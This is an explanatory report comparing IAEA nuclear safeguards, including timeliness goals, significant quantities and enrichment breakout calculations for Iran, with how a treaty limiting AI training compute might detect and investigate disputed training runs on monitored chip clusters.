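# Investigation time and breakout time in disputed AI training runs

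## Hardware alarms, disputed training runs and the two times compared

A treaty limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to detect when a state trains a larger system than the treaty allows, and a way to settle the matter if the state denies it. Investigation time is the period from the first alarm to a formal decision on whether a violation took place. Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain what the agreement is meant to prevent, once it starts breaking the agreement. The comparison comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have to find missing uranium or plutonium before a state can turn it into a weapon. No treaty limiting AI training is in force, so all the durations given for AI are estimates.

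A dispute under such a treaty might run as follows (the numbers are illustrative). A state declares 1,000 Nvidia H100 processors that form a cluster, a group of connected chips that can work on one task. It tells the monitors that the cluster answers customers' queries with existing AI models. Inspectors fit meters to the power supply and the network cables. After twelve days, the meter readings imply about 4 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, but the operator's logs show an almost idle cluster. When the monitor reports the gap, the operator replies that a software update broke the logging and that the chips were serving customers. The power readings are consistent with both customer use and training. If the operator is lying, the chips have spent twelve days on a secret training run, which continues while the two sides argue.

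The monitor's report is a hardware alarm, the 1,000 chips are the flagged cluster, and the state that controls them is the accused state. A verification body receives and investigates alarms for the treaty's members, and it has to reach a verdict.

### Training runs, FLOP and attestation

The AI models at issue are files of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set during a training run. The chips process a batch of text or other data, compute the error in the model's predictions, change the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this many times. Each chip does only part of the work, so the chips exchange results at every step, and a monitor can measure that traffic from outside. Developers usually begin with a long pre-training run on general data, followed by post-training, which adds skills such as following instructions. Running the finished model for users is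 called inference. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume on the same chips or on others.

The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), and the count is a product of four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

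An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips in the example reach 40 per cent of that, together they perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 4 × 10^23 in twelve days. A monitor can know the number of chips and the elapsed time well, but infers the share of the peak from power draw and traffic, so two honest estimates of the same twelve days can differ.

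Attestation would replace some of that inference with evidence from the chip. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into each chip. A monitor sends the chip a random number, and the chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), joins the fingerprint to the random number and signs both with its key. The monitor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the random number rules out the replay of an old answer. A valid signature shows that the chip is genuine and runs a particular version of the firmware, but it reveals what the chip has computed only if that firmware keeps a count nobody can falsify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI, describe remote attestation as an early-stage technology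 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that owners could get round it if nobody knew where their chips were, for instance by never installing the new firmware.

A mismatch between meter readings and logs is only one possible cause of an alarm. A chip might fail to attest, or attest to firmware that the treaty does not permit. A meter might stop reporting, or an inspector might find a broken seal, and the monitor then cannot confirm compliance or tell what happened in the meantime. Inspectors might also find a large group of chips in an undeclared building. A meter can stop reporting for many mundane reasons, but a large undeclared group of chips is hard to explain innocently.

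Traffic that looks like training in a cluster declared for inference is an intermediate case. Much post-training now has the model attempt thousands of problems and rewards the successes, and the attempts are themselves inference. A monitor who sees mostly inference with occasional bursts of weight updates may be looking at a prohibited run or at a busy commercial service that also does some permitted training. Scher and colleagues would start chip monitoring by distinguishing inference from training. They would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the hardware, because tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip still need development.

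### Two proposals

MIRI's draft agreement aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely, which it suggests could take decades. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and does not restrict smaller runs. The ceiling is deliberately low, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models they class as near the frontier in 2025.

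To make the ceiling verifiable, the member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take years to reach 10^24 FLOP at realistic speeds. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The draft would also allow the United States and China to check each other independently.

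A fixed ceiling becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as training itself. Compliance with these research restrictions would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, and the proposed means are interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

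If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of the 2025 book of that name, publishes a treaty text with the same two thresholds and more detailed procedures. It adds a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. A state must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, hand over the training code and give the verification body (the ISIA) supervised access to the data. If the ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, though the agency can extend the period without limit. The ISIA may also demand checkpoints during the run and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour.

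These rules fit declared runs better than disputed ones. The only deadline in the article on training is the 30 days for approval. A state that discovers a run above the ceiling must report and halt it, but a government that denies the run is unlikely to admit discovering it. The ISIA also keeps its information about declared runs to itself until it determines that a violation occurred. It then gives the other members enough to judge for themselves, so in a disputed case much of the persuading would begin after the ISIA's determination.

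The second proposal would let far more computing continue. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In its announcement, the group says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Commenters on the announcement describe a plan that holds back algorithmic progress while data centre construction continues. One would prefer heavy restrictions on computing power and less effort to stop better algorithms. Another objects that Plan A leaves researchers free to publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and someone points out in reply that the plan does try to slow such work.

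Under a deal of this kind, many large data centres would operate lawfully, so monitors could not treat a big cluster as suspicious in itself. They would have to audit each operator's declarations about its computing. The example at the start of this section, a declared cluster with a doubtful account of its use, would be the typical case. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would handle such cases alongside searches for hidden chips.

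### One timeline

Five intervals describe a disputed run from start to end. The last column assumes that the flagged cluster is secretly training a model with 10^24 FLOP, that it started on day 0, and that its speed stays constant.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | the violation | the first alarm | 12 days |
| Investigation time | the alarm | the verdict | unknown |
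| Response time | the verdict | an action that stops or offsets the violation | unknown |
| Breakout time | the violation | possession of what the agreement exists to prevent | 29 days |
| Remaining run time | the alarm | the end of the run | 17 days |

Action comes in time if

detection delay + investigation time + response time < breakout time.

If breakout means finishing this one run, subtracting the detection delay from both sides leaves a simpler test:

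investigation time + response time < remaining run time.

In the example, the verification body and the governments that act on its verdict have a total of 17 days after the alarm. A verdict on the fifteenth day would leave the governments two days to act.

The right-hand side of that inequality, the breakout time, is uncertain because investigators can estimate how much computation the cluster has done, but only the operator knows the planned size of the run. If the target were 5 × 10^24, the scale of gpt-oss-120B, the same cluster would need about 133 more days, and investigators would not have to hurry. If the operator were instead post-training an existing model, the cluster would have passed the 10^23 ceiling in the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It within three days, nine days before the alarm. The accused state can also shorten the breakout time after the alarm by adding chips or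 moving a checkpoint to an unflagged cluster. An interim measure, a temporary restriction between alarm and verdict that does not decide who is right, lengthens it.

The comparison also depends on when the violation begins. Under the reporting rule, a secret run meant to exceed 10^22 FLOP is a violation from its first day. An approved run that its operator lets grow past 10^24 FLOP becomes a violation only when it crosses that limit, and by then the model may be nearly finished. Even a very short detection delay could then leave almost no remaining run time.

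### Two meanings of "breakout"

In the timeline above, breakout ends when one prohibited model exists. Writers on AI agreements also use the word more broadly, to mean a state leaving or cheating on an agreement and gaining a lead that the others cannot undo. That takes more than one run. The state may have to gather chips, repeat failed runs and do research that the agreement had stopped, while its rivals react.

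Scher and colleagues consider this larger process when they answer the objection that their plan makes breakout time too short. They concede that as long as AI chips exist, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They would still keep the chips to preserve the safe use of existing models, and would rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

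A verdict reached after a run has ended may therefore still be useful. That depends on how much one extra model is worth, which depends partly on who was ahead. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. President Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* in September 2026. A trailing state that cheats for two months has probably not overtaken anyone, but a leading state that does so may be too far ahead to catch.

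Better algorithms could shorten breakout time in both senses. One participant in the discussion of Plan A considered a case where the United States and China both know an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence. Each could then run such systems in secret, and a treaty monitor that counts chips in large data centres would have little to raise an alarm about.

### Where diplomacy stands

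Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and the United States and China have agreed to much less so far. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither side's published account includes a limit on computation or any provision for inspections. The White House gave no date for the channel to start. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump told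 reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China.

The talks planned for November came closest to the subject of time limits. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. Such a deadline would apply to notification, which would come before any investigation. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, spoke on 10 November of exchanges on testing advanced models before release, on human control and on a direct channel for serious incidents, but did not say whether the channel was working.

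Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the same summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments' AI dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both had confirmed 27 November for the next round, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming.

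## How nuclear safeguards set detection deadlines and estimate breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and measurements, called safeguards, to check that states do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards when they joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA aims for timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use, but the agreement does not define "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers supplied numbers for both in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

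Those numbers are limits on how long detection may take. Governments and independent analysts separately estimate breakout time, which usually means the time a nuclear programme would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state has to separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

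The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for processing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold for low-enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kg of U-235, because the state would still have to enrich it and would lose some U-235 in the waste.

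Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state already has every factory it needs, has rehearsed the processes with substitute metals, and has built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to transport the diverted material and assemble the device.

IAEA (2002), the previous edition of the glossary, defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and stated that it should roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon. Planners use this estimate to decide how often to inspect.

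### The timeliness goals

The timeliness goals are the target detection times for broad classes of material. In the table, the quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition, which the IAEA published in 2002.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg U-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
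| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated (used) fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg U-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the upper end of the conversion range, so a state that works quickly could finish before the inspectors return. For metal, even a state at the slow end of the range would finish long before they return. Suppose inspectors count the plutonium in a store on 1 March and plan to come back on 31 March. The state removes 8 kg on 2 March and finishes making bomb parts between 9 and 12 March. The inspectors find the gap about three weeks later, which still meets the IAEA's goal.

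Between the yearly stocktakes, inspectors make interim visits to check for the sudden removal of a significant quantity. A state could instead take small amounts over many months, and inspectors look for that in the yearly material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The unexplained difference should be zero in a store of sealed items, but it almost never is in a plant that handles liquids or powders, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when it closes the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium. An unexplained difference of 0.5 to 1 per cent would be 4 to 8 kg, and 8 kg is one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran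 concludes that a state with one of these could remove 8 kg in about a month without being noticed. More frequent visits would not help much there, since the missing amount lies within the measurement error.

Inspectors could flag smaller differences, but honest operators would then trigger more alarms. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA described setting the false-alarm probability at 5 per cent or less to limit the number of discrepancies its staff had to investigate. A designer of hardware alarms for AI chips would face the same trade-off.

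### Critics of the goals, and the IAEA's case

Cochran, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, tested the estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days against the first uranium bomb. American factories had produced only about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, roughly 3 kg more than went into the weapon. The last parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing two days to transport the metal to Los Alamos, he concluded that the laboratory made the final parts in nine days or less. He therefore accepted the estimate and found it puzzling that the detection goal was a month.

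He also argued that even a month is too little time for IAEA staff to write a report, for the agency's Board of Governors to refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, and for diplomacy to stop the state. If he is right, no inspection schedule is adequate for a state that holds plutonium metal, because the state could turn diverted metal into bomb parts before the political response could stop it. The remaining way to gain time would be to keep such material out of the state's hands, so that it would have to start from something that takes longer to turn into a weapon.

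NRDC also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. It estimated that a technically skilled state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Smaller amounts would be harder to detect, and a state would obtain them sooner.

One defense of the IAEA's numbers is that its advisers offered them as guidelines for allocating inspection effort. The conversion times assume that a state has secretly built and rehearsed everything in advance, and most states would be slower. In the IAEA's account, safeguards also work by deterrence, since a state considering diversion must weigh the risk of early discovery. The safeguards agreements oblige the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from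 member states kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

These are good reasons for a modest inspection schedule, but a government that starts with metal and is ready to accept the consequences of discovery could still finish its bomb parts before inspectors find out. Deterrence also depends on how other governments would respond to an alarm, which the IAEA does not control.

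The agency did not always meet the goals either. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws on the IAEA's annual implementation reports. In 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities with material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment, and partly met them at another 7 per cent. A missed goal is not evidence of diversion, and the IAEA gave more weight to accounting for the quantities of material than to timeliness. The reports later became less informative. The 2010 edition no longer separated timeliness from quantity, and the 2015 edition gave no figures on goal attainment.

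### Longer intervals under integrated safeguards

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded by drafting an additional protocol, which states may adopt on top of their basic agreement. It requires them to report much more about their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

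This conclusion undermines the assumption behind the conversion times, because a state with no hidden plants would have to build them before it could use diverted material. Inspectors can therefore visit less often. From 2002 the IAEA combined the old and new measures for such states under the name integrated safeguards. Among other changes, it lengthened the interval for used fuel from three months to a year. FDD reproduces figures from 2010 that suggest how much effort this saved. In states with integrated safeguards, inspectors made 634 visits to 186 power reactors, or 3.4 each. In states that had the broader conclusion but had not fully moved to the new system, they made 112 visits to 17 reactors, or 6.6 each. Reactor types vary between the two groups, so integrated safeguards may account for only part of the difference.

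The IAEA compensated for longer intervals between inspections by making them unpredictable. An inspector may arrive at short notice on a randomly chosen day. If visits follow a known monthly schedule, a state can begin a violation the day after one and expect weeks without inspectors. To illustrate, if the same twelve visits a year fell on random days, at least one would land inside any given ten-day period about 28 per cent of the time. A random schedule therefore deters better than a fixed one with the same number of visits.

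Since 2011 the agency has moved further from uniform inspection intervals. For each state, it traces the plausible routes to one significant quantity and sets detection targets along them. Inspectors still refer to the timeliness goals in the table for states where the agency has not drawn the broader conclusion, but the system now puts more emphasis on searching for hidden plants. An arms agreement on AI could similarly accept slower checks on declared clusters in a state where inspectors had good grounds to believe that no secret clusters existed. This approach would fail if secret clusters did exist, because inspectors would already have reduced their visits.

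### No deadline for a verdict

A timeliness goal covers the time until the IAEA detects a diversion, but not the time inspectors then take to establish what happened or governments take to respond. If records and stocks disagree, inspectors have found only a discrepancy, which may have an innocent cause. If they cannot explain it, the IAEA may treat it as a possible anomaly, a category that also covers broken seals, tampering with cameras and denial of access. The agency then asks for explanations and further access, and such inquiries have lasted years.

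After an inspection, the IAEA usually sends the state a written statement of results within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether the two sides have resolved them. Under the additional protocol, it must tell the state the outcome of an inquiry into a question or inconsistency within 30 days. The 30 days start only when the agency has established the result, so they don't limit how long the inquiry takes. Neither period prevents an inspector from raising a problem on the day of the visit. But in the plutonium example, a written statement sent 60 days after the visit of 31 March would arrive on 30 May, more than two months after the bomb parts were ready.

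According to FDD, the IAEA's internal criteria in 2000 also limited how long its staff could take to resolve anomalies. The IAEA counted a timeliness goal as fully met only if staff kept within those limits, and as partly met if they overran by no more than 30 per cent. An overrun lowered the agency's own score for that facility but did not lead to a finding against the state.

In the timeline for an AI dispute, the timeliness goal would correspond to a limit on the detection delay. The IAEA originally let that delay approach the whole conversion time, so its method leaves no time for investigation or response if the state is as well prepared as the planners assume. Using the method for AI would require a separate limit for each interval in the timeline.

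### Calculating a breakout time

Conversion times apply to a state that already has the material. Breakout estimates usually cover an earlier step, in which a state with an enrichment plant makes highly enriched uranium from a less enriched stock. Most modern plants use centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in a chain called a cascade.

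The calculation begins with a mass balance. A plant splits its feed (F) into an enriched product (P) and a depleted waste, the tails (W). If x stands for the fraction of U-235 in each stream, then

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

so that F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W).

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They assign each stream a value per kilogram that depends on its enrichment, and count the work as the increase in total value:

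V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

With this form of V, a centrifuge does the same amount of work at any enrichment, so a plant's capacity is the number of machines times the output of each.

Take one significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The product weighs 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg. The feed is natural uranium with 0.711 per cent U-235, and the plant leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. The mass balance gives about 6,060 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, and the work comes to

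49 + 34,828 − 29,517 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. Estimates of an IR-1's output mostly lie between 0.8 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.9, the plant produces about 4,550 SWU a year, so the 5,360 SWU needed for 25 kg of U-235 takes 5,360 / 4,550 = 1.18 years, or 14 months. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's rule of thumb that 5,000 SWU a year yields 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium. This is consistent with the 5,360 SWU figure, because Miller counts 25 kg of uranium and the IAEA counts 25 kg of U-235, which takes 27.8 kg of 90 per cent uranium.

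A state can reduce the enrichment work, and so finish sooner, by using more natural uranium. If the plant leaves 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, it uses about 8 tonnes of natural uranium and finishes seven weeks sooner. The amount of enriched uranium needed for one weapon matters even more. Breakout time is proportional to that amount, so if it were one-eighth as large, as NRDC argues, the 14 months would shrink to less than two.

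Breakout time, like the time a training run takes, is the amount of work left divided by the rate at which machines do it, so it is shorter for a state that has already done some of the work.

### How an enriched stockpile shortens the time

Most of the work in enrichment comes at the start. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the limit under the Iran deal, has about 26. A state that starts with the enriched uranium has already removed most of the uranium-238 it needs to remove. The table repeats the calculation for other starting materials, with the same 5,060 centrifuges and the same tails.

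| Starting enrichment | Feed for 25 kg of U-235 at 90 per cent | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67 per cent | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

A state with uranium at 60 per cent has done about 98 per cent of the enrichment work. If it has material to spare, it can cut the last step by half. Stopping when the tails fall to 20 per cent takes about 49 kg of feed and 62 SWU, or five days of work for the same centrifuges. A breakout estimate that counts only centrifuges can therefore be wrong by a factor of fifty or more. A saved checkpoint would similarly shorten the time needed to finish a training run.

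### Iran's estimates, from a year to a week

In negotiating the 2015 deal, the Obama administration set a target that, for the first ten years, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two to three months before the agreement. Besides limiting the centrifuges, the deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Using all of it would save about 940 of the 5,360 SWU and cut the 14 months to between 11 and 12. The estimate is about ten and a half months if each IR-1 delivers 1 SWU a year, and 13 months if each delivers 0.8. The simple formula therefore comes close to the target, although American officials also had to consider how fast Iran could reinstall the centrifuges it had put into storage.

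The negotiators lengthened the breakout time to a year instead of relying on ever faster inspections. Inspectors had frequent access to the enrichment plants and would probably have noticed a change within days or weeks, leaving most of the year for investigation and for the other governments to respond. The deal also set a time limit for disputes over access to suspected sites.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step. It began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021 and installed more advanced centrifuges. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put breakout time at about 12 days. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks in July 2024. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran probably needed less than a week. One weapon takes 62 SWU, and doing that work in a week requires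 a capacity of about 3,200 SWU a year, less than the IR-1s allowed under the deal could supply. Most of the fall in breakout time from a year to a week was therefore due to the stockpile of enriched uranium.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed the plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That uranium contained about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors did not return to the three bombed sites for the rest of the year. They could not confirm where the uranium was or whether Iran could recover it.

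Estimates made since the strikes have therefore had to assume values for both the stock and the surviving centrifuges. The Pentagon said in July 2025 that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said days earlier that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months. Both statements can be true because rebuilding a whole programme takes longer than running a few cascades.

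If Iran still had access to its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, a small plant with a capacity of 500 SWU a year could bring enough of it to weapon grade for one bomb in about 45 days. Miller calculated that a centrifuge plant with ten times that capacity would fit in about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts, which makes such plants hard to find. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time considerably, but nobody outside Iran could confirm by how much without verifying the stock.

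### What breakout estimates leave out

A breakout estimate covers only the time a state needs to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. The state must then turn the enriched gas into finished metal parts, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks, and assemble them into a working device. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could produce the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon. The IAEA's conversion times assume that the state has done most of the preparation in advance, and an outside analyst rarely knows whether it has.

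The formula also treats a plant as an ideal cascade running without interruption. In practice, IR-1 centrifuges break down often, engineers may have to reconnect the pipes before they can enrich to 90 per cent, and operators who have never done this might have to repeat steps. A government might also be unwilling to expose itself for a single untested weapon, and building several would take longer. Because the formula omits these delays, the published figure is shorter than the time needed to build a usable arsenal.

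Hidden sites have the opposite effect. Estimates for declared plants assume the state uses equipment inspectors know about, but a state that intends to cheat might prefer to build elsewhere. Miller noted that inspectors could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity. An operator could understate it, produce extra low-enriched uranium after the monthly visit and send that to a secret plant. The secret plant could then be much smaller than one fed with natural uranium. In that case the violation starts long before the first alarm, when much of the breakout time may already have passed.

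A breakout estimate also does not measure intention. For several years, Iran could have produced a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium within days, but American intelligence agencies still judged that it had not decided to build a bomb.

Governments nevertheless tend to plan around the production of the material, because enrichment plants are the part of a weapons programme that inspectors can watch best. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium fits into a few small containers, and the workshops that shape it need little space or power. Once the uranium leaves a monitored plant, inspectors may be unable to find it, even if the state still needs many months to finish the weapon.

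## How long a prohibited training run takes

The formula for counting FLOP also gives the length of a training run, with FLOP in the place of separative work and chips in the place of centrifuges:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of their peak performance that chips achieve, falls when they wait for data from their own memory or for results from other chips.

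An H100's peak speed is about twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A developer who can train in 8 bits therefore needs about half the time. MIRI's draft treaty counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so using the less precise format does not lower a run's counted compute.

### Run times by cluster size

Scher and colleagues used the formula to help choose their limit on unmonitored clusters, which is 16 H100-equivalents. They assume 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then delivers about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and sixteen deliver 1.58 × 10^16. A run at the size that needs approval takes

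10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

On sixteen chips, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes 731 days, or two years, and a run at the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP takes 73 days. The chips' owner could cross the approval threshold in a week without anyone watching. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters of H100s.

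| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |

The 1,000-chip cluster in the opening example needed 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP because that example assumed 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors who cannot tell which number format a cluster uses would have to allow for the shorter time that a faster format would take.

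MIRI's timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring also seems to match run times. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The smallest cluster in each range would need 1.2, 12, 117 and 731 days respectively to reach 10^24 FLOP, so each deadline falls at or just before the time that cluster could finish. The IAEA matched its detection times to conversion times in a similar way, and the two approaches have a similar weakness. Under MIRI's timetable, a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish within three hours, well before the end of the first day.

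### Compared with real training runs

In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's ceiling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 58 days to complete this run at the speed assumed in the table.

Real runs have been slower. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that pre-training its V3 model took about 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which works out to 54 days. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of the speed in the table. At DeepSeek's speed, 10,000 chips would take nearly four days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take about six months for a run the size of Grok 4. The table's times are therefore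 closer to a lower limit than to a forecast. A treaty body might still prefer them for planning, since a well-prepared cheat could get closer to the table's speed than a company using a new method.

Around 2024, developers' largest training runs, including Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models, excluding those adapted from existing models, had grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. It estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six). Most of that growth came from using more and faster chips.

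These durations are weak evidence of how long a cheating state would need, because a company with a bigger cluster usually trains a bigger model and still spends two or three months on it. A state that used the same cluster only to pass 10^24 FLOP would finish the day it started. If it wanted a model to rival the largest commercial ones, its run would also last months.

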